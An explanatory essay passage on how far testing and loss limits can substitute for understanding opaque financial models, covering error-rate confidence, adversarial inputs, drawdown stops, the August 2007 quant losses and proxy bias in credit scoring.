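We rely on many things we don't understand, such as medicines and car brakes, because someone has tested them. Testing works best when there are many cases, they resemble the ones that will come up later, and mistakes show up quickly. If a model makes no serious error in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a tester can be 95% confident, without looking inside the model, that its rate of serious errors on such cases is below about 0.1%. That is useful to know, although for a lender with a million applications a year it still allows up to about 1,000 serious errors annually.

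The guarantee covers only cases like those tested. A lender that has tested its model in a good year has learned little about how it would perform in a recession, and recessions are infrequent, so data on them builds up slowly. Deep networks can also go wrong on cases that look almost the same as ones they get right. In *Monsters in the deep*, a 2024 Bank of England speech, Hall recalls that researchers changed a picture too slightly for people to notice, and a network misclassified it. He asks whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise turn a "buy" signal into a "strong sell", either by chance or because someone arranged it. Developers can search for such cases and train the network on those they find, but they may miss others.

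Limits are meant for the failures that testing missed. They do cap losses, but they are poor at telling a broken model from an unlucky one. Suppose a strategy has a yearly volatility of 10% and, while it works, earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate, so that its Sharpe ratio is 1. The fund stops it when it has fallen a given distance from its highest point. If *d* is that distance, μ the yearly return and σ the volatility, the average time until the stop is

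(σ² / 2μ²) × (e^(2μd/σ²) − 1 − 2μd/σ²),

or d²/σ² if the strategy has stopped earning anything. This assumes a fixed stake, independent returns and no interest.

| Limit | Average time to stop a strategy that still works | Average time to stop one that no longer earns anything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years |

The fund will often switch off a good strategy under the tight limit. It rarely makes that mistake under the loose limit, but it keeps a useless strategy for four years on average and loses a fifth of its stake's peak value.

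A limit can also cause a loss. In August 2007, many funds that picked stocks by computer suffered sudden losses in an otherwise calm market. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one or more funds quickly sold a large portfolio, causing losses at funds with similar holdings and making them sell too. A simple strategy they simulated lost about 7% in three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. A fund with a 5% limit would have sold near the bottom. The only problem with its model was that too many other funds had similar ones, and a manager who had known what her model tracked might have guessed that.

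A model can cause harm without breaching any limit. For example, a credit model that uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity may still make steady profits. Testers can find the problem by comparing refusal rates between groups, but only if they suspect it and have the data.

Tests and limits therefore seem a fair substitute for understanding in the clearing bank, where mistakes cost little and a phone call uncovers them. They are a poorer substitute for understanding BlackRock's redemption model, whose worst mistakes would come all at once in conditions that nobody could test in advance. Even partial understanding makes tests and limits work better, because people then know what to test. A trader who knows that her complicated model mostly follows momentum can run it on every sharp reversal in the past data, see how much it would have lost, and set her limit accordingly.
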